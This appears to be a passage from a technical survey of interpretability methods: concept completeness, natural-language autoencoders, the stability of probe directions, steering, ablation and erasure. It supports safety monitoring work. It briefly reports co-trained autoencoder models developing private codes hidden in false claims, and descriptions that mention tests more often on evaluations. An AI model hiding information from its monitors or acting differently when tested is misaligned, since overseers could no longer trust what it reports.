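This kind of test is older than its use on language models. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) asked whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a classifier's predictions. They split the network into a first part, which produces the activation, and a second part h, which turns it into a prediction. A learned function g converts the concept scores v(x) back into an activation for h:

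```
completeness = (best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) over all g − chance)
               / (accuracy of the original network − chance)
```

Completeness is 0 if predictions from the scores are no better than guessing and 1 if the scores preserve the network's full accuracy. It is measured for a set of concepts as a whole. Suppose a network outputs whether an odd number of ten independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Any nine of them have a completeness of 0, because the tenth can always reverse the answer, while all ten together have a completeness of 1. A concept's score may therefore be essential in combination with others even if it looks useless alone.

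Yeh and colleagues applied this to a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They discovered four concepts, two matching negative phrases and two matching positive ones. Together, the four had a completeness of 0.97, which means the network was still about 89% accurate when it received only what g could rebuild from them. But the formula compares only accuracies, so a high score doesn't show that the original and rebuilt networks make the same mistakes.

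A bigger weakness is that g is loosely constrained. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units, and its output doesn't have to resemble the original activation. If a score just repeats the network's final decision, g can return one typical activation for "positive" and another for "negative", and completeness will be 1. For a single yes-or-no concept, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proved that the measure depends only on how well the concept predicts the network's output. A refusal probe could therefore have a completeness of 1 without revealing why the model refuses. The affine decoder avoids this problem because it has to approximate the original activation and is much less flexible.

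### Rebuilding an activation from English text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) reconstructs activations from a written description instead of the scores. It uses two language models, both built from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and applies a learned affine map to its own activation at the last token to produce ĥ. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error between h and ĥ.

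The two models started from summaries written by Claude and at that stage explained 30–40% of the variance. Further training raised this to 60–80% in three Claude models. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts about the text and the model's behaviour, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to have any semantic relation to the activation. Some early runs without starting summaries degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up. To keep the text in normal English, they start from summaries and penalize drift from that style. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, so they found little evidence of a hidden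 code.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the claims are true. The descriptions often contained invented details, such as a historical source that the text never mentioned, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The paper recommends reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming findings by other methods.

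Later work on open models found larger problems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four released autoencoders. A language model given only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, but the source text contradicted or failed to support over 75% of the descriptions' claims. In new training runs on three models, an index combining such claims with writing defects correlated with the variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96. Both quantities change during training, so the correlations don't establish that better reconstruction causes more false claims. Some unsupported claims may also accurately describe what the model expects to come next.

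Lek and colleagues also show that squared error can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two still average to (0, 0). The best guess under squared error is therefore no closer than before, and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from one released autoencoder, replaced single claims with false alternatives, and rebuilt the activations from the edited text. Reconstruction was good overall, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method also missed information known to be in the activations. Reconstruction remained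 good after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject of the text.

Dingeto found private codes on artificial data. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser made false claims that the reconstructor trained with it had learned to decode. A separately trained reconstructor gained little from these false claims but still benefited from true ones, so reconstructing with an independent decoder is a good check whenever an encoder and decoder were trained together. A fixed affine map with a decoder fitted afterwards doesn't have this problem, because the map's scores cannot adapt to the decoder.

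Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even perfect reconstruction would only show that a description identifies an activation, as a serial number identifies a car without describing its engine. Their objection is strongest for claims about the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions referred to a test more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to do so less after Claude rewrote the prompts to look realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Devbunova found this confound in probes for evaluation awareness, and the same remedy would help here, which is to rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format and check whether the descriptions start to mention a test.

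## Testing stability and uniqueness

Two people who fit a map to the same model will usually use different example prompts, and perhaps different random seeds or penalties. The map is stable if these differences change it little. If their directions differ widely, a finding such as "the deception direction is close to the harm direction" may be true of only one sample. A stable map may still not be unique, because a procedure can return the same direction every time even though many other directions would classify the examples, or steer the model, equally well.

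### Refitting the map

To test stability, keep the model fixed, refit the map several times, and change one thing at a time:

| Change between fits | What a large difference suggests | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves of the data | There are too few examples | The full dataset gives a more stable map than either half |
| Bootstrap resamples, drawn from the data with replacement | The same | Resamples share examples, so they agree too well |
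| Random seed | The optimiser stopped early, or several solutions are equally good | A difference in means has no seed |
| Penalty, tokens or prompt format | The direction depends on choices that the concept's name does not settle | Undo any rescaling before comparing |
| Dataset or generator | The direction includes the habits of one source | Every source needs examples of both classes |

Disjoint halves of the data give the most trustworthy estimate of sampling noise. If the two classes did not differ, difference-in-means directions from two bootstrap resamples would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both resamples contain the chance difference in the original sample. The cosine between directions from disjoint halves would average about zero.

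Changing the seed has little effect on simple probes. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the random starting point of a logistic regression on a small network for tabular data, and the variability of the concept vectors hardly changed. This is expected because penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, which any good optimiser should reach. Most of the variability came from which comparison examples they sampled.

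Changing the settings can move many directions together. When Scherbakov and colleagues changed the prompt format around their stories, the ten largest principal components accounted for 71–75% of the resulting shifts across all 1,036 concepts, compared with 0.2–0.3% for shifts in random directions. Sampling noise would not be so concentrated. The number of stories a concept needed was at most weakly correlated with how much it shifted with the format (rank correlations of at most 0.13 in absolute value), so one kind of stability does not reliably predict the other.

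### Comparing directions and subspaces

For single directions, the cosine between fits is enough. It should be signed, because a direction that reverses between fits would turn a harm score into a harmlessness score.

Subspaces need principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Set those two vectors aside, look for the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to them, and continue until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, a single decomposition gives all the angles:

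1. Convert each set of directions into perpendicular vectors of length one with the same span, and put them into the columns of Q₁ and Q₂.
2. Compute the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂.
3. Take the inverse cosine of each singular value.

For example, suppose two fits of a two-dimensional map gave these directions:

```
fit 1: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0)
fit 2: (0.576, 0.768, 0.28, 0) and (−0.64, 0.48, 0, 0.6)

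Q₁ᵀQ₂ has rows (0.576, −0.64) and (0.768, 0.48)
singular values: 0.96 and 0.80
principal angles: 16° and 37°
```

Comparing the axes one by one gives cosines of only 0.576 and 0.48, or angles of 55° and 61°. The planes are much closer to each other than their axes are, because the second fit also rotated the axes within the plane. This rotation doesn't matter if the goal is only to remove the plane from the activations, but it does change the named score reported for each axis.

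It is best to report every angle. If four directions of a five-dimensional map are stable and the fifth is mostly noise, the smallest angle will look excellent and the average will look acceptable, while the largest will be close to 90°.

The angles also need a baseline. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined how three language models represent the quantities in two-digit arithmetic, such as digits and carries. It compared the subspaces of different concepts with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same sizes, and counted two concepts as overlapping if their smallest angle was more than 10° below the 5th percentile of the random pairs. Depending on the model and task, 78–91% of concept pairs overlapped. This criterion is fairly lenient. The concept subspaces had a median of nine dimensions, and the smallest angle between two random nine-dimensional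 subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is about 85°. Two concepts can therefore count as overlapping if a single direction in one subspace is about 75° from a direction in the other.

As with reconstruction, random subspaces of the whole activation space are too weak a baseline when the activations vary in only a few dimensions. Maps of the same size fitted to shuffled labels are a fairer baseline, since their directions will lie where the activations vary.

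### How many examples a direction needs

The best measurements of how stability grows with data come from Feature Stories, the dataset of paired stories on opposite concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from different numbers of stories in three models. The table gives the range of the three medians:

| Stories per side | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between independent directions |
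|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, matched pairs kept together | – | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, matched pairs kept together | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, the directions already classify well, yet two independent ones are typically more than 60° apart. A short derivation explains most of this pattern. Let δ be the true difference between the class averages and D its squared length. Let T be the variance within each class, added up over all coordinates and assumed equal for both classes. With n examples per class, two independent samples give

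```
d₁ = δ + e₁
d₂ = δ + e₂

average of d₁·d₂ = D
average of ‖d₁‖² = D + T/n + T/n = D + 2T/n

cosine ≈ D / (D + 2T/n)
```

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and average to zero, so they drop out of d₁·d₂. They still add to the length of each estimate, since each class average contributes T/n. The formula takes a ratio of averages, which is a good approximation when the noise is spread over many dimensions.

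We can estimate 2T/D from the eight-story result, using the middle of its range, and predict the others:

```
n = 8:   0.43 = 1 / (1 + (2T/D)/8), so 2T/D ≈ 10.6
n = 128: 1 / (1 + 10.6/128) ≈ 0.92    measured: 0.91–0.93
n = 500: 1 / (1 + 10.6/500) ≈ 0.98    measured: 0.994–0.995
```

The prediction for 128 stories is accurate, but the one for 500 is too low, corresponding to an angle of about 12° when the measured angle is 6°. This is probably because the two sides were drawn independently in the samples of 8 to 128 stories, while each story was kept with its matched opposite in the samples of 250 and 500. Two stories about the same nurse share much of their random variation, and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. If we fit the formula to the 250-story result instead, 2T/D falls to about 2.8, and the prediction for 500 stories is 0.994. By this estimate, keeping pairs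 together helped as much as using nearly four times as many stories.

The same formula is useful when you have only one dataset. If directions from its two halves have a cosine of c, then

```
two datasets of the full size would agree at 2c / (1 + c)
one full-size estimate has cosine √(2c / (1 + c)) with the true δ

c = 0.80: 0.89 and 0.94
```

Here the "true" direction is the one we would get from unlimited data of the same kind. Each estimate is closer to this direction than to another estimate, because noise affects both estimates but not the true direction.

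A toy dataset shows why AUROC improves sooner. Suppose the activations have 85 independent coordinates with variance 1 within each class, and the class averages are 4 apart. Then D = 16, T = 85 and 2T/D ≈ 10.6, as in the stories. A direction from eight examples per class has a typical cosine of √0.43 ≈ 0.66 with δ, so it keeps 66% of the gap:

```
true direction:    gap 4.0 standard deviations, AUROC ≈ 0.998
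8-example estimate: gap 2.6 standard deviations, AUROC ≈ 0.97
```

The noise is spread over so many coordinates that it adds little to the variation in scores in any one direction, but it contributes more than half of the vector's squared length. AUROC in the stories was below 0.97, probably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

Some concepts need more stories than others, and their order is similar across models. When concepts were ranked by how well their independent directions agreed, the average rank correlation between models was 0.94. A small pilot can help with planning. A concept's held-out AUROC with eight stories per side had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the agreement of its directions at 250 stories, higher than for any other pilot size.

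### The 1/N rule and its exception

For many concepts, positive examples are scarce but ordinary text is plentiful. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed this case, with a fixed set of concept examples and a growing number N of random comparison examples. They proved that for penalised logistic regression, under certain conditions,

```
√N (w_N − w_∞) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ
total variance of w_N ≈ trace(Σ) / N
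```

Here w_N is the weight vector fitted with N random examples, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of its coordinates. Ten times as many random examples reduce this variance by a factor of ten. The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the weights converge to some limit w_∞, and gives the speed of that convergence. For a difference in means, an elementary calculation shows that the variance of the direction is exactly T₀/N, where T₀ is the total variance of the random examples.

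The limit depends on the concept examples, which never change in this analysis. If another researcher would also have collected different concept examples, their noise remains however large N becomes. For a difference in means with n concept examples of total variance T₁:

```
total variance = T₁/n + T₀/N

T₁ = T₀ = 1, n = 50:
N = 50:   0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040
N = 500:  0.020 + 0.002 = 0.022
N = 5,000: 0.020 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.020
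```

With only 50 harmful prompts, even millions of harmless ones could at best halve the variance. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that increasing the number of concept examples also stabilised the vectors.

The main experiments covered image, tabular, text and multimodal models, with N from 10 to 300 and 50 vectors at each size. The variance generally fell roughly as 1/N, though it did not always approach zero. At one layer of CLIP, a model that links images and text, the best-fitting curve for logistic regression was 6.72/N + 0.079. At N = 300, the constant makes up more than three-quarters of the fitted variance, so adding more random examples would help little. For a difference in means at one layer of a BERT text classifier, the fitted constant was practically zero.

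Variance also depends on the length of the vectors, which can make comparisons between fitting methods misleading. In one experiment, stronger regularisation reduced the variance of the weight vectors. But regularisation also shortens these vectors, and shorter vectors vary less even if their directions are just as unstable. Scaling every vector to length one before measuring the variance would remove the effect of length.

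The 1/N rule fails for some scores that depend on a threshold. The concept activation vector method usually reports the share of a class's examples for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the model's score for that class. For "striped" and "zebra", this is the share of zebra images that the model would classify more confidently as zebras after a small step towards "striped". The estimated effect of the step on a single image follows the 1/N rule, but the share of positive effects often stopped becoming more stable as N grew.

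Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images for which the effect is close to zero. Suppose the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 1/√N:

| True effect | Wrong sign at N = 100 | Wrong sign at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 38% |
| 0 | Random sign | Random sign |

The signs for images in the last row keep changing between fits, however many random examples are used. If these images make up a fifth of the class and change sign together, the score can jump by 0.2 from one fit to the next. Dividing the random examples among several fits and averaging the scores reduces the variance in proportion to the number of fits.

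The share of transcripts that a monitor flags also depends on thresholding a score. Few transcripts will score exactly at the threshold, so this share should eventually settle, but if many score close to it, many flags can still change between fits. Counting the transcripts that switch sides when the map is refitted is useful because a high cosine between the directions doesn't show how many do.

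### Different directions that do the same job

A direction can be stable across refits without being the only one that fits well. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal, x₁ = x₂. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then produce identical scores, although the first two are perpendicular. Ridge regression gives the two coordinates equal weights in every sample, because equal weights have the smallest penalty among those that produce the same scores. The direction is therefore perfectly stable across refits, but the equal weighting comes from the penalty, and the model itself might use only x₁.

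Testing uniqueness requires deliberately looking for alternatives. One way is to remove the fitted direction from the activations and train a new probe on what remains, as Shah and colleagues did for harm. If the new probe performs nearly as well on held-out data, the original direction is one of several. Another way is to compare the directions found by methods that optimise different things, such as a difference in means and a discriminant.

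Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the stronger argument that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Their proof uses a linear approximation. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activation changes the model's output scores by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. If some vector v₀ has Jv₀ = 0, then

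```
J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv
```

and v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would work too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

This is correct for a single prompt, but J differs from prompt to prompt. A vector that changes nothing for one prompt may change the output for another, and the proof needs a v₀ that works for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that many such vectors exist, because the activations of their two models varied in only 57 to 139 dimensions. They measured this on 200 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions. The estimate is also based on where activations vary, not on what later layers respond to. For example, activations vary very little along the refusal directions that Reblitz-Richardson measured.

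They tested five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a difference in means v from 50 pairs of prompts, added random perpendicular vectors to it, and had classifiers rate the steered replies. Averaged over ten random vectors, the ratings differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for every trait in both models, which they consider negligible. However, the random vectors had length one and v was not scaled, so the random vectors may have been small compared with v.

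They also compared v with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the ratings differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Vectors that point in such different directions may have produced similar ratings because they are interchangeable, because neither had much effect on the trait, or because the classifier missed the effect.

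The model's raw output scores suggest that the vectors are not equivalent. In a further test, the added perpendicular vector had the same length as v:

| Model | Change in output scores from the added vector, relative to the change from steering with v |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85–105% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54–84% |

If the added vectors had been of the kind in the proof, these figures would be close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the outputs less than replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding the random vector's, so we would expect a larger change anyway. If both effects are equally large and independent, the ratio of the first change to the second should be about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

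The experiments therefore support the weaker conclusion that many different vectors can give similar ratings for one trait while changing the model's output in other ways, so a successful steering test doesn't identify the direction that represents the trait. More detailed measurements can rule out some candidates. For example, the 11 refusal directions described earlier produced similar refusal rates but different types of refusal.

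### Features that change while their span stays the same

Random seeds affect sparse autoencoders much more, which matters for any map built from autoencoder features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if any feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

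About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, but 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. With longer training, the share of these unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Most unstable features responded to surface patterns, such as words beginning with certain letters. Removing them affected reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

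The unstable features had a similar span from seed to seed, which suggests they were not simply noise. The main directions among one autoencoder's unstable features accounted for most of the variation among another's. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because the span's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of an average feature. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions, which worked about as well on other seeds as on the seed it was trained on (F1 of roughly 0.7).

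This can happen when many features lie in only a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 within a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in another autoencoder only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in two dimensions are hard to tell apart, and each autoencoder covers the plane with a different set of directions.

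Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) point out in *Invariant Atoms* that infinitely many rotated sets of axes span the same subspace, so finding the subspace does not determine the axes. To choose among these sets, they also require that paraphrases cause little movement along any axis and that a change of meaning involve only a few axes. In a labelled map, the labels determine the axes. If autoencoder features share only their span across seeds, it is reasonable to remove or monitor the span as a whole, but not to report a named score for each feature.

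Comparing features across seeds can also expose autoencoder features that only look meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared with another seed.

### Confounds that survive every refit

If all harmful examples share a property that the harmless ones lack, every resample of the data contains that difference, so the map always includes it. More data of this kind makes the map more stable but not more correct.

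A confound can even improve the results of a stability test. In the toy dataset with 85 coordinates, suppose the two classes also differ by 6 in text length, in a direction perpendicular to harm. D then rises from 16 to 16 + 36 = 52, while T stays the same:

| Data | Cosine between samples of 8 | Cosine between samples of 128 | Cosine with the harm direction, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without confound | 0.43 | 0.92 | 1 |
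| With confound | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The confounded direction is more reproducible at every sample size, but it ends up 56° from the harm direction. An estimate from only eight clean examples is typically closer, at about 49° (a cosine of 0.66).

Vocabulary may have this effect in Feature Stories. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions converged faster when the two sides of a pair used more different words. A simple comparison of word frequencies predicted the speed of convergence with a rank correlation of about 0.6, slightly better than a combination of five word statistics in two of the three models. Truthfulness against lying and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5% of pairs in every model. A story about a liar can use much the same words as one about an honest person, so these concepts need more examples. If another concept converges faster,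 that may partly reflect its vocabulary and is not evidence that the model represents it more clearly.

Another risk is that the structure is real but belongs to a different concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit might measure the product 21 instead. Kumar and colleagues looked for geometric shapes, such as spirals, that the activations form as a number changes. They then removed the subspaces of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for each shape, compared with a smooth curve, became stronger. It did not in 81% of 1,330 cases, and they call these shapes "inherited". The share depends on their list of related concepts and on counting even a small decrease as inheritance. Still, the shapes for answer digits and carries were inherited in all 217 cases, as the arithmetic would suggest. Similarly, a safety map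 meant to measure harmful intent could instead measure mentions of weapons.

Refitting on a new source of data can reveal a confound that the old source contained, as changing the generator did in Feature Stories. If only one source is available, you can try to subtract the confounds you are able to measure. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, did this for a model of molecules written as text, where a probe for a chemical property might only measure the length of the string. They predicted each property y from the confounds C alone and probed for the remainder:

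```
y_res = y − g(C)
```

Here g is the fitted prediction, and C contained string length, two counts of special tokens and a measure of token variety. A probe that still predicts y_res on held-out data must use something beyond these confounds. For a harm label, C could include length, punctuation and the source dataset, with g giving the probability of harm. If every source has only one label, this leaves nothing to test, as with shuffling labels within each source. The method also cannot correct for unmeasured confounds, and it removes some real signal when the property and the confound are truly connected, as when more detailed instructions are both longer and more dangerous.

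## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

A probe can read a property that the model never uses, because the probe's weights don't depend on those of later layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 Small. Each MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 coordinates, which the output matrix maps to 768. The activation can therefore change in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the rest of the model, while a probe can read all of them. The residual stream isn't guaranteed to have such dimensions, but it keeps much of what earlier layers wrote, so it may also contain properties that later layers don't use. A later layer may also use a property for one purpose, such as choosing words, and ignore it for another, such as deciding whether to refuse.

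To find out whether the model uses a property, you have to change the activation while the model runs and see what happens to its behaviour.

### Three interventions

Let r be a concept direction of length one, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the safety subspace. The three standard interventions are

```
steering:  h′ = h + αr
ablation:  h′ = h − QQᵀh
swapping:  h′ = h + QQᵀ(h_other − h)
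```

Swapping, or activation patching, replaces an activation's component in the subspace with the one from another input and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. For example, you could replace a harmless request's component with the one from a matched harmful request.

If steering works, a change along r is enough to change the behaviour. If ablation works, the behaviour needed something in the subspace. If swapping works, the difference between two real inputs within the subspace is enough, so the effect doesn't depend on an arbitrary α. Failures are harder to interpret, as a small model with four coordinates shows:

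```
the model refuses if max(h₁, h₂) + h₃ > 0.5
harmful requests:  (1, 1, 0, 1)
harmless requests: (0, 0, 0, 0)
```

| Subspace | AUROC | Add 1, harmless request | Ablate, harmful request | Swap harmful part into harmless request | Swap harmless part into harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | Refuses | Still refuses | Refuses | Still refuses |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
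| h₃ | 0.5 | Refuses | Still refuses | Still answers | Still refuses |
| h₄ | 1 | Still answers | Still refuses | Still answers | Still refuses |

The coordinate h₄ can be read perfectly but affects nothing. Steering with h₃ works, but h₃ is zero for every real request, so it cannot be how the model recognises harm. The model uses h₁, but ablating h₁ changes nothing because h₂ holds a copy. Swapping in only one direction would give a misleading result for h₁, so it is worth swapping in both directions.

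Even when steering clearly works, it doesn't establish the mechanism. Barez and colleagues treat it as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation, since the added vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### When steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the "logit lens" predicts steering results. The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer, applies the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens, and checks whether the right token ranks highest. Billa computed steering directions as differences in means for 24 concepts with two possible answers each. In five models, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

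By comparison, a trained probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of which layers would respond to steering. In Gemma 2 2B, logistic regression was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in early layers had no effect on the answer. Steering from London towards Paris also had no effect at the middle layer, where many people steer by default, but at layer 22 of 26 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

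Part of the correlation is trivial, because concepts with a logit-lens accuracy near zero also have a steering effect near zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 in two models, though it stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Gender was one exception, because its lens accuracy was 0.50 but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, but that would still have left plenty of room for it to rise.

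These results are more useful for controlling a model than for finding out what it uses. Near the last layer, the added vector goes almost directly into the token scores, so success may show little more than that the direction raises the score of a particular word. Failure in an early layer doesn't show that the model ignores the property, because later layers may process it nonlinearly before it affects the output. This probably happens with geography questions, where the logit lens was 28% accurate at its best layer, while a small neural network got every answer right from the same activations.

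Billa's main experiments also cover only one-token answers. In a separate demonstration with a small Llama model, refusal could already be steered from the middle layer, so safety properties need not follow the same pattern as recall of a capital city.

### Directions that steer but fail the ablation test

Many papers validate a direction by detection and steering alone. In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher added ablation as a necessity check and applied all three tests to refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. The directions came from a difference in means or from logistic regression. According to the post, every direction detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and the behaviour changed steadily as the steering strength increased. The results of ablation depended on the fitting method:

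| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raises it by 3 percentage points | Reduces it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduces it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Does not reduce it | Does not reduce it at three of four checkpoints |

The post's table lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference in means in Mistral, which is an exception to the claim about detection. Still, someone who checked only steering would have accepted every direction in the table, including several whose removal did not eliminate the behaviour.

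The post's explanation is that a difference in means can combine the direction the model uses with a confound, such as formality. If the confound is much larger, ablation supposedly removes the confound and leaves the useful direction mostly intact. This is only partly right, because removing the difference in means makes the two averages equal in every coordinate, including the useful one. Suppose the first coordinate matters to the model and the second is a confound:

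```
difference in means: (1, 10), harmless average: (0, 0)

harmful request with the confound:    (1, 10) → (0, 0)
harmful request without the confound: (1, 0)  → (0.99, −0.10)
```

The explanation therefore works only for activations where the confound doesn't accompany the property. These activations may well have been common, because the author fitted each direction on labelled examples but removed it at every token.

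To fix this, the author removed the direction of largest variation within the classes and then recomputed the difference in means. In Gemma, ablating the new direction lowered refusal by 17 percentage points. The post proposes using the corrected direction whenever its cosine with the original is below 0.80. A direction that passed the ablation test existed in 17 of the 22 cases, and this rule found one in all 17. However, the author chose the threshold on the same 22 cases and says that it may not transfer to other properties. The protocol also treats a failed ablation as proof that no linear direction at that layer would work, but it ablates only the direction the rule selects.

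### Erasing a property completely

Ablating one direction may leave other directions from which a linear probe can still read the property. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes all linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, restate the theorem behind it: no affine classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average activation. For a yes-or-no property, the LEACE formula simplifies to

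```
h′ = h − δ × w·(h − h̄) / (w·δ), with w = C⁻¹δ
```

Here δ is the difference in means, h̄ the overall average and C the covariance of all the activations. The formula measures the property with the discriminant weights w and subtracts it along the pattern δ, so it needs both of the directions that came up in fitting the map. In the two-coordinate example from that section, w is proportional to (2, 0.5), and both class averages move to the overall average:

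```
harmful average:  (6, 2) − 0.5 × (2, 2) = (5, 1)
harmless average: (4, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (5, 1)

average squared change to an activation
ordinary ablation of δ:                      22.5
ablation of δ with the average put back:      4.5
LEACE:                                        3.6
```

All three operations make the averages equal, but ordinary ablation changes the activations about six times as much as LEACE. With ordinary ablation, it is therefore harder to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from losing the property or from general disruption.

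Singh and colleagues used the same theory to find the smallest affine change that makes the class averages equal when only one class may move. That change adds the difference in means to the class, which gives a mathematical justification for a common way of steering. They also point out that erasing a property can backfire, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. An erasure test should therefore check whether the gap in behaviour between the two classes closes, as well as whether the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer.

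If the model's behaviour stays the same after erasure, it may still have been using the property. One possibility is that it uses the property nonlinearly, since equal averages only rule out linear classifiers. For example:

```
honest replies:    h = 0
deceptive replies: h = +1 or −1, equally often

averages: 0 and 0, so LEACE changes nothing
|h|:      0 and 1, so a nonlinear layer can separate them perfectly
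```

The property may also come back. Attention can copy it from tokens you left unedited, or a later layer may recompute it from other information. Makelov and colleagues add that the model may store the property in several places or have backup components that become active only after the edit. To check, you can train new probes, including a nonlinear one, on the layers after the erasure. If they perform no better than chance and the behaviour is still unchanged, the case that the model doesn't need the property is much stronger.

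Behaviour also has to be measured precisely enough. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests before erasure and 88 of another 100 afterwards, the true drop could be as large as 11 percentage points (with 95% confidence). Using the same requests both times usually narrows this range.

### The subspace illusion

Swapping looks like the safest of the three interventions because it uses only values from real inputs. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can still create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Suppose activations have two coordinates and only the second affects the output. Two inputs produce the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the second coordinate never varies. Now swap along the diagonal:

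```
v = (1, 1)/√2
A = (1, 0),  v·A = 1/√2
B = (−1, 0), v·B = −1/√2

B′ = B + (v·A − v·B) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)
```

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. A and B differ in the first coordinate, which is disconnected from the output. The swap along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the second coordinate, which is normally dormant but affects the output. Someone who saw only the changed output would wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal.

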